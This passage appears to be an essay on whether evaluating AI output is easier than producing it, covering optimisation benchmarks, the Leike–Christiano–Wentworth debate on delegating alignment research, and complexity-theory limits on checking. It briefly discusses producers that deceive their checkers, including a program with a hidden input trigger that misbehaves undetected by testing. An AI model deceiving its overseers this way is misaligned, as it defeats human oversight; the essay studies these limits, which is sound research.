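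Benchmarks that measure optimality leave the check to conventional software. *ConstraintBench* (2026) gives models 200 optimisation problems and counts a valid solution as optimal if its value is within 0.1% of the value that the commercial solver Gurobi has proved to be the best. *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) and *ProtoReasoning* (2025) use planning software to find the best plan, then compare the model's plan with it. Wei calls this front-loading. Someone does the hard work in advance, which makes it easy to check a solution against the answer key.

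A brief search turned up no experiment that gives a model a valid solution and asks whether a better one exists. Such an experiment would need to use solutions that differ only slightly in quality, such as a route of 1,001 kilometres when the shortest may be 1,000. It would also have to report separately how often the model accepts suboptimal solutions and how often it rejects optimal ones, because a single accuracy figure can mean little, as GPT-4's colouring results show.

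### The dispute over delegating work

People who hope to delegate difficult research to AI, especially *alignment research* (which aims to make AI systems do what people intend), often argue that they could check the results. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while leading alignment research at OpenAI, Leike (2023) argues that evaluation is easier than generation in a great many fields. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can choose a smartphone they couldn't build. A programmer who is told which line of code is wrong and which input makes it fail can confirm the bug much more easily than find it. Leike grants exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, but he thinks the principle holds for research.

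Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, gives similar examples. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. It is easier for physicists to confirm that quantum mechanics explains their experiments than it would have been to invent the theory, and testing a quantum computer is much easier than building one.

Wentworth replies that in many fields most of the work is figuring out which questions to ask. A customer can see that an app runs but may not think to ask whether it has security holes, or whether another programmer could modify it later. He thinks a checker needs much of the same expertise as the producer. Examples are hard to give because people can't report flaws they haven't noticed. Others add that checking gets harder when the producer wants to deceive. Even an honest mistake can be hard to find. In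 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the error.

Christiano argues that someone who tries to make a chip that people will think is useful usually ends up making a useful chip. He thinks a chip that only seems useful is possible but harder to make, and that recognising a good argument against it is easier than designing the deception. This depends on somebody finding that argument. Leike would have AI assistants look for it. In Saunders and colleagues' work on self-critiquing models, model-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. To test whether assistants help, Leike suggests that researchers put a subtle flaw into an answer and show people either the original or the flawed version, with or without an assistant. But planted flaws may differ from those a capable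 model would introduce itself.

Part of the disagreement is about whether checking is *easier* than producing or just *easy*. If a program takes 1,000 hours to write and 100 hours to check, checking is ten times easier, but a reviewer still can't do it in an afternoon. A defender of Christiano's view made the same distinction about household goods, arguing that unnoticed flaws in a fridge are a counterexample only if building a better fridge is easier than noticing them. That comparison is enough to decide whether to buy a fridge or build one. But someone who has to rely on a piece of safety research also needs to know how likely it is that serious flaws remain, and they can't work that out from the ratio between the two efforts.

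### Which theorems bear on the dispute

Leike cites the belief that P ≠ NP as a familiar example of his principle. That belief supports the principle only for claims with short certificates, such as "this input makes the program fail". The results on optimality and robustness are evidence against the principle for claims that no better plan exists, or that no input makes the program fail.

Leike's proposal contains claims of both kinds. He describes a series of levels, in which people evaluate the simplest tasks alone and harder ones with help from assistants trained at the level below. The claim that alignment research at the second level has no flaws people could confirm if someone pointed them out has the form of a coNP claim, since a single such flaw refutes it. If P ≠ NP, no fast assistant can find every such flaw in every case, so an assistant's failure to find one doesn't prove that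 none exists. Leike calls knowing when to trust the assistant a core open problem.

The argument about short lists of candidates also applies to research proposals. If a funder has ten, confirming that one is the most promising is about as hard as choosing it, even in fields where finished results are easy to check.

The hardness theorems are about the worst case, which matters more when the producer is dishonest. A dishonest programmer can deliberately write a program that is especially hard to check, which an honest one might never do. For example, a program can scramble its input, compare the result with a stored value, and misbehave if they match. Testing would almost certainly never trigger this, but someone reading the code could still notice the suspicious line and demand a program without it.

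Checking a fully formal proof takes time polynomial in its length. The error in Kempe's proof survived because readers missed it, so it is not evidence about complexity. Complexity theory doesn't predict how often people or language models make such mistakes.

### Tasks with no formal statement

One of Wentworth's examples is a shopper who wants the fridge that is best by their own long-term values. The difficulty is in defining "best". If the shopper had a rule for scoring fridges, they could easily score every fridge in the shop and take the best. Without one, nobody can describe a procedure, however slow, that picks the right fridge. By contrast, counting the satisfying assignments of a Boolean formula may take exponential time, but the procedure is known. No complexity class applies to the shopper's problem until someone defines "best".

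Sometimes a checker lacks the necessary evidence. Wentworth imagines a product with 100 parts, each made by a different worker, that fails at its only launch. The workers don't have enough information to determine whether their own part caused the failure, however long they compute.

A similar problem arises when a language model turns a company's written description of an optimisation problem into a formal program. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) treats checking this translation without a correct version for comparison as a central obstacle to using such systems. Its tests look for violations of properties that any correct program must have. For the firm that sells gravel and sand, more available driving time can never lower the best possible profit, so a program in which it does must be wrong. But a program that gives the loading time for a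 tonne of gravel as three hours instead of two would pass that test. The solver would then find the best plan for the wrong problem, and the dual prices would prove only that the plan is optimal for that problem.
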